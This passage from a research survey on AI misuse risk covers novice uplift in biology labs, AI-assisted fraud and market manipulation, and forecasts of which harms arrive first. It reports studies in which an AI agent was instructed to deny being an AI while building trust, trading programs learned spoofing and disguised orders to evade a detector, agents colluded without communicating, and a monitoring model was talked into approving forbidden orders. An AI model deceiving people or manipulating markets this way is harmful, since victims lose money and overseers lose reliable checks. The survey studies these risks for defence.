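A model can write a laboratory protocol, but somebody still has to carry it out. The threat model in this section is a person who wants to make a dangerous organism, whether they have never worked in a laboratory or have years of training. Nearly all the evidence concerns novices.

Any laboratory procedure, harmless or not, involves much the same steps.

| Step | Label | What would change the label |
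|---|---|---|
| Write the protocol | Text | Nobody has written down how to do part of the work |
| Obtain equipment and materials | Access | The person already works in an equipped laboratory |
| Carry out the protocol | Hands and materials | An automated laboratory accepts written orders |
| See whether it is working | Screen, sight or sound | Instruments report the result as numbers |
| Work out what went wrong | Text | The fault lies in how somebody handles the tools |

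A model that did both text steps perfectly would still leave three steps for the person to do. The studies in this section also don't cover anything beyond laboratory work, and anyone who wanted to cause harm would have more to do after that.

### Writing the protocol

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. The same odds ratio would put the model users' success rate at 34% if the internet group's were 10%, and at 82% if it were 50%.

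AISI scores the feasibility of AI-generated protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring. A good score therefore suggests that a competent person could make the protocol work, but not that the model that wrote it could. By this standard, models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. They take seconds to write one, while an expert takes several hours.

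*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of computer-based work. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models from 2025 raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16, close to AISI's. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41%, experts 31%, and novices without models 10%.

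Models working alone often did even better than novices with access to them. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. Many of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when the models' answers differed. Their own judgement evidently lowered their scores, though on one set of very hard general questions they scored 28% and the best model scored 21%.

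Models gave novices no advantage on a long virology task, where they scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone had received the paper describing the method, which left little for a model to find. The task also had other problems, including model refusals and incomplete instructions. If this explanation is right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and explaining what experts have already written. A model would then be less useful to someone who had the right paper, and perhaps even less useful to someone who had read many papers.

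### Troubleshooting on paper

Laboratory work often fails, so a novice also needs to be able to find out why. The best-known test of this skill is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Its 322 questions describe practical problems and test basic knowledge, tacit knowledge and the ability to interpret images. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. Each question includes several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it identifies every true one.

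Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences. That score is better than it sounds, because each question has five statements and all five must be judged correctly. Someone who is right about each statement 75% of the time would get only 24% of the questions right. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it before its release in April 2026, higher than any expert who had taken the test. That is equivalent to judging each statement correctly about 88% of the time.

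In the July 2026 version of the VCT, 172 of the 279 questions need an image, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for the other 107. Experts scored 21.1% on that text-only part, about the same as on the original test, so the images do not seem to make the questions much harder for people. *Reasoning4Sciences* also notes that text-only parts of such tests show the same main trends. The models' lead over experts therefore does not depend on interpreting images.

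In AISI's tests, the first model to beat experts at written troubleshooting appeared around mid-2024. No model beat experts until around mid-2025 on questions that used the kind of photograph a novice might take when an experiment goes wrong. The hypothesis predicts this delay of about a year. AISI ran both tests on the same subject, although the two sets of questions differed in more than their pictures.

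Even a perfect score on the VCT would overstate what a model can do for a beginner, because whoever wrote the question had already noticed the problem, which a beginner might not, described it in technical language and chosen a useful picture. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, similarly criticizes existing tests for relying on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

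Models are also weak at deciding what to do next, although this is a text task. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked each to choose the next step. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right new one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria came from what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks.

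### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest test of whether such help lets novices do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the test, which had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests.

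Participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk. Participants received objectives but no protocols, chose their own supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask another person for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

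Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The paper also gives the rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
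|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

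So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have cut success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, and the probability that it helped at all was about 86%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight.

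People with models also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with models completed the step than of people without them (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17). These 21 results are weaker evidence than the count suggests because they are not independent. Somebody who starts a task early has a better chance of reaching every later step. Another analysis avoids this problem by considering how far each person got in each task. In that analysis, the probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

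Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That comparison slightly favours YouTube, because participants could split their questions among several chatbots. But a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, while a written answer can only describe them. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing something.

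Participants might have got more help from the models. Two fifths never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. Participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model did better. Neither pattern is strong evidence about cause, since people may ask more questions because they are diligent or because they are stuck.

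The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, buy supplies, or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they also could not study at home or consult a friend, and they had to stop after eight weeks. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that trials like this may underestimate models because people are slow to learn how to use them and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

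The result still surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely given that result. The smaller increase makes sense if they expected other steps to limit most attempts.

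### How much of the failure was bad advice

Only 12 of the 77 people with AI models assembled the DNA. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them, and both choices need only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, so the failures at first seemed to come from poor manual skill.

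In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
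| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The models had often given wrong advice on these choices, so a purely textual step was also a bottleneck. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If the choices had stayed the same but nobody had made a mistake at the bench, there would have been 29. By this rough calculation, bad choices and bad technique prevented similar numbers of successes.

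The 41% could be too high or too low. People who chose correctly may have been more capable overall, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench. Some may also have reached the right choice only after spending weeks on a wrong one, and would have had time for more attempts if they had known sooner. The figures cover only people who had models. Since 18% of the internet group succeeded at the same task, wrong advice is a better explanation for the models' lack of advantage than for the task's difficulty.

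Better advice on this task would have had only a limited effect on the trial's result. Of the 12 people who assembled the DNA, four also completed the other two core tasks. If 25 people had assembled it and the same third had completed the other two tasks, about eight of the 77 would have finished all three, or roughly 11%. That is twice the actual rate but well below the 27% that forecasters had expected.

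According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's result is therefore partly out of date, and a repeat would probably find more uplift. It is hard to say how much more, because a correct answer helps only if the novice asks for it, recognises it and acts on it. Even with correct answers, the main obstacle would be the bench work, where about three in five people failed even after choosing correctly.

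These errors also matter for the hypothesis because in mid-2025 models still failed some steps that need only text. AISI found the same weakness that year in its tests of DNA design, where models could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to put them together in the correct order.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers disagree about how long hands-on laboratory work will remain an obstacle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier. Zhang and colleagues think models may be lowering the barrier, but they too describe expertise and tacit knowledge as historically among the most important obstacles to biological weapons. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping a culture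 uncontaminated may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would explain the preference for YouTube.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Some tacit knowledge is muscle memory, some is expert judgement that people could write down but seldom do, and some exists only within a team whose members know different things. They estimate how long a person needs to acquire each kind.

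| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse would not require it. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire basic skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a biological engineering competition.

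Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so their results show that the skills can be taught, but not that somebody could learn them alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it gives some support to each side. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far fewer succeeded at the later tasks.

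The trial was too short to be conclusive. Its 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, the lower end of what Jia and colleagues think a whole procedure requires. Someone who failed in that time might succeed after six months of practice, or might keep making the same mistake. The virus in the trial was also simpler to make than some that cause disease, so succeeding with it would not guarantee success with a harder one.

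Knowing which skills a harmful procedure requires, and how long a person who meant harm would keep practising, would do the most to resolve the dispute. Researchers have good reasons not to publish details of the required skills. The evidence against the barrier also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. SecureBio built the VCT, took part in both the reanalysis and the study by Zhang and colleagues, and employs the scientists who wrote the attack on the "myth".

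The dispute matters less for a trained biologist, who already has most of the manual skills and, like the sound crew in the party example, mainly lacks what the model could supply. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, the model often discussed sensitive subjects in general terms but withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would limit the model's usefulness to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan their research.

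A trial with novices therefore provides little evidence about the people who may gain most. According to METR's post, trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

### Ordering laboratory work in writing

A person who can't do the bench work might hire a contract laboratory, which carries out experiments for paying customers. This replaces the need for skill with a need for access, meaning money and a customer identity that the laboratory will accept. The laboratory's trained staff can question or refuse an order, and firms that make DNA to order can screen requests.

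In some legitimate research, AI already directs the design of experiments and people carry them out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early examples of this, and describes automating the physical work as a future possibility that builds on early demonstrations.

Genome design shows how much work such a division leaves to people. A genome can be stored as a string of letters, so designing one is close to a text task, though not one for an ordinary chatbot. In August 2026, King and colleagues at Stanford reported that they had used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature.

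The design was only a file until specialists turned it into DNA, grew the virus and tested whether it worked. Testing may also limit how fast such a model can improve, because checking whether a genome works takes laboratory time. Biological design therefore shows that a model's output can be text and still be hard to check.

Automated laboratories could remove more of the manual work. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the instruments that perform them, so the person who asks for an experiment does not need to know how to do it. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

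People still built and configured AutoDNA's laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. Turner points out that the work neither shows that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system nor measures how much it would help them.

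Models can already write some of the necessary commands. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on a SecureBio test of three computer-based tasks, including programming a liquid-handling robot. If a laboratory accepts such commands for every step of a protocol, someone with access can carry out the protocol by sending text instead of doing the work by hand. Few people have access to such a laboratory, and its owners can decide whose orders to accept and check what each order would make.

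## Assessing financial manipulation and fraud

Financial manipulation and fraud cover four threats that require different capabilities. A fraudster can talk a victim into sending money. An investor can spread a false story and profit when the price moves. A trader can mislead other traders by placing orders, without writing to anyone. A group of trading programs can jointly move prices, even if nobody planned it.

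| Threat | Central step | Label | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by conversation | Win somebody's trust and ask for money | Text | Messaging accounts and a way to receive the money |
| False or promotional messages | Write something that makes others buy or sell | Text | An audience, a trading account and capital |
| Manipulation through orders | Place and cancel orders that mislead other traders | Text, but numbers and speed matter more than language | A trading account, capital and a fast connection |
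| Coordination among trading agents | React to prices in ways that move the market or raise joint profits | Text, but the agents need not exchange any messages | Several funded accounts |

All four central steps count as text because software can place trading orders through an API. But the label doesn't show how quickly a step must happen or whether a language model is the best program for it, and both matter a lot in markets.

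### Fraud by conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) calls these scams "inherently text-based" because criminals build the intimacy through long typed conversations, with much of the text scripted. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside the scams, mainly in compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the low-level workers had survived human trafficking.

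The scams have three stages, which the study calls Hook, Line and Sinker. Workers first contact many strangers and drop the unpromising ones, then spend weeks or months building trust with the rest. Senior staff then take over to extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the last stage, management, money laundering and technical systems.

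If a model did all the work of the first two stages, the human labour behind each victim could fall by a factor of at most 1/0.13, or about 7.7, according to the speed-up formula from the party example. A syndicate still could not take on 7.7 times as many victims, because its senior staff would become the bottleneck.

All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. This is uplift, since a worker still ran each conversation. Insiders said the main barrier to full automation was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. The scams also routinely included short video calls with a swapped face, so they were not purely textual. A later section covers this kind of deception.

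Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust without a worker. They told participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

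Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported more trust in the AI agent than in the human partner (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the agent's app, compared with 18% who installed the human's. AI's lead over human debaters depended on long, fast replies. This agent wrote short messages and waited before answering, so attentiveness is a likelier explanation for its advantage. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, and some described it as a good listener.

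The difference in installations is less certain than it looks in percentages, which represent only about ten people for one partner and four for the other. Everyone received both requests. If the partners were equally persuasive, a difference this large would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people agreed to both. The partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, which may not have been equally appealing.

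The experiment also differed from a real scam in ways that could have skewed the result in either direction. Experienced criminals might have done better than the university staff, and people who were lonelier or less familiar with technology than the participants might have trusted the agent more. But installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings, and a real target can stop replying on the first day.

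After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that the signs were visible to anyone who had a reason to look. If so, warning people could help.

Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and no tool flagged any conversation for the right reason. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did catch 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting conversation looks like an ordinary friendship until someone mentions money, and by then a human specialist may have taken over.

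The remaining obstacle is access, which organised criminals can buy. Syndicates paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a profile, and Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years. A lone fraudster with the same model but no laundering network would find it much harder to keep the money.

### False messages that move prices

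In 2000 a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company, wiped $2.2 billion off its market value in 16 minutes. People could already write convincing falsehoods without a language model, and the harder part is reaching enough investors who believe them. The person behind the fake also needs capital to profit, because even a well-written fake that moves a share price by 10% earns only about $100 on a $1,000 bet.

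AI may make the audience easier to reach. Most people never see a given headline, or see it and do nothing, but a trading agent that monitors the news reads whatever its feed contains and can act at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position in a share and then showed them false news. All three sold everything in response to one fake headline, and again in response to the old Emulex release.

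Wang and Saxena put agents that decided this way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run. The agents' orders arrived so close together that the trading pause American exchanges use for large shares did not start in any of 300 runs. Automatic halts and firm loss limits prevented the crashes, as long as they took effect without waiting for the model's decision.

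The simulation probably exaggerates the danger from today's agents. Each simulated agent sold its whole position in a single order, and the agents' behaviour came from only three models. A real market would also contain investors who checked the story or bought at the lower price. But none of the 15 academic papers that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a way to stop trading without consulting the model, and none of the seven that released code enforced a loss limit outside the model. Commercial products may be better protected.

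### Manipulation through orders

An exchange's order book lists the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Spoofers deceive through the quantity, price and timing of their orders, without making a false statement in words.

AI has discovered spoofing in simulated markets without using language. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes a simulated trader that learned by reinforcement, or trial and error. Its only objective was to maximise profit, and it found spoofing by itself once it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a program learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as those of a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time. When researchers trained it against a detector, it eventually had to become an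 honest market maker to avoid being caught.

Byrd published the first of these results in 2022, before today's language-model agents existed. A list of skills that need only text would therefore have been a poor guide to which kind of AI would learn market manipulation first. A better explanation is that success is easy to check, because a simulator can calculate a trader's profit after every action.

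*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would break trading rules while doing legitimate work. The study ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated market, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had to either buy a set quantity cheaply or act as a market maker. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and the model made one decision every minute.

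Software raised an alert if the orders matched any of four patterns, three of which resembled spoofing. Every alert was for the fourth, a self-match, in which the model's new order traded with one of its earlier orders. Traders sometimes do this deliberately to fake activity, but a careless market maker can do it by accident. With no controls in place, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 with and without the reminder.

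Nandi and colleagues also tried gates, automatic checks that reject certain orders before they reach the market. Alerts fell to zero, but Sonnet still submitted 16 orders that would have traded with its own orders, and the gate blocked them. The drop in alerts therefore doesn't show that the models had started to comply. The strictest gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%.

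Manipulation that the rules do not cover can also occur without any alerts. Nandi and colleagues ran search programs that found profitable ways to mislead the market without setting off any of the four alerts. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 manipulative sessions tested, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions, so a broker that used it would have to investigate many honest customers.

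The absence of spoofing alerts is more informative, but it is weak evidence about rare events. Even if all 1,680 sessions were independent and typical of real trading, a true rate as high as one in 560 would produce no alerts about 5% of the time. At that rate, 150,000 agents trading for one session each would set off about 270 alerts. The models also had honest instructions, so the result can't show what they would do for a dishonest customer.

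Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to replace the search programs and design orders that would profit while evading the rules. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. They tried only one model and one wording of the request. The refusals might hinder someone who relies on Sonnet, but the search programs had already designed such orders without a language model.

Speed is another reason to use a different kind of program. Nandi and colleagues calibrated part of their simulator with records of five Nasdaq shares from one day in June 2012. The order book for each share changed between 148,000 and 669,000 times, or roughly 380 to 1,700 times a minute over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. If a model decides once a minute, the information it used for one decision is long out of date before the next. The model could instead write a conventional program to trade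 on its behalf, which is a text task. The trader would then need money for market data and a fast connection.

Language models also do not reliably apply numerical rules that they can state correctly. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) recorded the orders that models submitted in a simulated market and the reasons they gave. An older DeepSeek model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond a daily limit of 10%, and then tried to sell at that price while stating that the order complied. Among newer models, the simulator rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. Some of these rejections resulted from details that the prompt had left out. Astra's figure is low partly because it submitted no orders in about 42% of its sessions.

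The same weakness affects models that look for manipulation. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a conventional detector trained on labelled examples beat all the language models given the same evidence. Claude Fable also became more likely to approve a forbidden order after reading the trader's justification for it. A language model that monitors trading may therefore be open to persuasion, unlike a numerical detector.

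### Coordination without an agreement

Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy aggressively, the price jumps and neither makes much. They would share a larger profit if both bought slowly, but each is tempted to buy faster than the other. Human traders usually need an explicit agreement to resist that temptation.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which simple learning programs took the speculators' place. Each program keeps a table of numbers, one for every combination of market situation and possible action. The number, called Q, estimates the long-run profit from taking that action. After each trade the program updates it, in the standard form of the method, as follows:

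new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and γ is the weight on future profit. The formula does not involve language, and the programs did not send each other messages.

The programs still earned more than competing traders should, but the reason depended on how much random trading there was. When there was little, each program learned that aggressive buying or selling would push the price past a threshold and trigger aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot, a few unlucky losses led the programs to avoid aggressive trading altogether, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, the programs did not collude. When they did collude, the market became less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price, and prices carried less information.

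In a second set of experiments, programs that could plan ahead learned to work together to push a share's price away from its real value and then unwind their positions, at the expense of investors who follow trends. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why this should be difficult. Once the price is far from the real value, each participant has a reason to abandon the plan, but if the price stays close to it, the others have little means of punishing anyone who drops out. The programs overcame both problems when trend-following was strong.

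Language can help agents coordinate, though they can also do so without it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Their tendency to collude varied by model and with instructions about oversight or urgency.

The experiments show that collusion without communication is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would happen on an exchange. Goldstein considers such simulations credible evidence about real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, do not know that they are in an experiment. However, the programs could practise repeatedly in the same simplified market, whereas a real trader loses money while learning and faces rivals who change their strategies.

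They also make it harder to say who is responsible. A person who deploys several agents to rig a price is manipulating the market, but a firm that tells its agent only to maximise profit may end up with similar trading that nobody at the firm wanted. Regulators investigating collusion have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, as Goldstein points out, and these simulations contained neither.

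### Instability that nobody intends

Agents can also destabilise a market without anyone intending to profit. In Wang and Saxena's simulation of a crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker and no false news. Agents built on the same model may reach the same decision from the same information, so having more of them adds less variety than it seems to. Wang and Saxena cite a study of prediction markets in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

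The Bank of England's warnings in 2026 mostly concern this kind of instability. In April, the Bank said it was using simulations to study "herding" that could amplify selloffs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could make prices more volatile if they responded similarly to the same triggers.

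The warnings broadened in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month, the full committee also examined what happens when agents at different institutions react to similar information or to each other, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

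These warnings concern what could happen, and the Bank has not reported a crash caused by AI agents. In the speech, Breeden used the words "market meltdown" only to ask whether markets need kill switches in case faulty models cause one, though Wang and Saxena write that the Bank warned of a meltdown. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

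Breeden's most immediate worry about financial stability was cyberattacks. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, had jointly set out how firms should prepare for cyber risks from the most capable models. The Bank and the FCA also run a consortium that is considering how to govern autonomous agents in finance.

Deliberate manipulation and unintended instability call for different defences. The threat of prosecution may deter a manipulator, but it will not stop the agents of a thousand honest customers from all selling at once. Trading halts and limits on losses can reduce the damage in both cases.

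### Accounts, capital, speed and surveillance

Brokers have begun to let agents trade in customers' accounts. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. This removes some of the obstacles outside text, but not all of them.

| Bottleneck | What changes when a broker lets agents trade |
|---|---|
| Verified account | The agent can use its customer's account, but it gains no identity of its own |
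| Capital | The agent can spend only what the customer has put in |
| Speed | Nobody has to approve each order, but the model still takes time to decide |
| Market surveillance | The broker can still check orders and close the account |

Agent access mainly adds convenience for someone who already has an account and money. It doesn't provide capital, and a manipulator who needs many accounts still has to find people to open them or steal identities. Agent access therefore mainly affects the number of manipulation attempts and market stability, because many customers can now leave a model to trade all day without approving each order.

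Cryptocurrency gives agents more freedom. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, describes software that lets a model directly control a digital wallet, including the secret keys that authorise payments. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only gives advice to one that manages money without human approval of individual transactions. In early 2026, the technical standards for payments by agents were mostly drafts or in limited use, though the Machine Payments Protocol was already running. A wallet lets an agent hold funds without a bank account, but a fraudster who wants ordinary money may still have to pass an exchange's identity checks.

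An attacker could do without accounts or capital by influencing agents that other people have funded. Wang and Saxena consider this a serious risk because a compromised agent already has its owner's money and permission to trade. The broker's identity checks would not help, since every account would belong to a real customer. Protection would have to come from limits that the model can't override, surveillance that compares orders across accounts, and agents that check a story with a second source before acting on it.

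## Comparing the expected order with the harms recorded so far

In the step tables, seven of the eight steps in extorting money from a hospital need only text, compared with two of five in swaying a referendum and two of five in making an organism. If domains with a larger share of text-only steps cause harm sooner, hacking should have caused documented harm well before the other two. Financial threats are harder to place because their central steps need only text, but they also require accounts or money.

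### What people expected

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected tailored phishing, automated hacking, voice imitation, mass-produced propaganda and drone attacks. The report has no chapter on biological weapons.

Brundage and colleagues listed signs that AI would soon do a task well, but they did not rank these threats by date. The task might have a perfect simulation, quick signals of progress, plenty of records of people doing it successfully, or little need for common sense. None of these signs depends on text. In 2018 image generators could already produce faces that looked almost like photographs, and companies were commercialising software that imitated voices. Brundage and colleagues warned that people could use both for impersonation. They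 also noted that much of robotics had changed far less over the previous decade.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations of its Gemini 1.0 models covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread and sustain itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. Testers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They could examine all four areas largely through text and commands.

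Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, came close to assuming that dangerous AI would be text-native, imagining AI that acts like a remote worker and can converse and write code but can't do jobs that require being physically present. Yet the paper's list of capabilities that should trigger costly safeguards began with chemical and biological weapons, because Karnofsky chose threats by the damage they could do. One criterion was a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion. Karnofsky gave fraud as an example of a threat that might not qualify, since banks could respond to early incidents before losses grew that large. The list may correctly identify the most serious threats, but it can't be used to predict the order in which they will occur.

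*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) rated 18 models available by July 2025 as green (manageable risk), yellow (stronger safeguards needed) or red (intolerable risk). Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none had reached it for cyber offence. For biology, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

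The zones do not form a common scale, so these ratings do not establish that persuasion is ahead of hacking. To succeed on the persuasion test, a model had to cause a significant shift in the opinions of people or other models, while the harder cyber test required a working attack on a software flaw. A model could therefore reach the yellow zone for persuasion with a much less impressive performance than it would need for hacking.

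In an updated assessment with the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive, though this time they measured only how well one model persuaded another. Cyber agents still consistently failed tasks that required long planning, and seldom recovered from a mistake. That weakness did not last long. The assessment included models available up to the end of January, and by May Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

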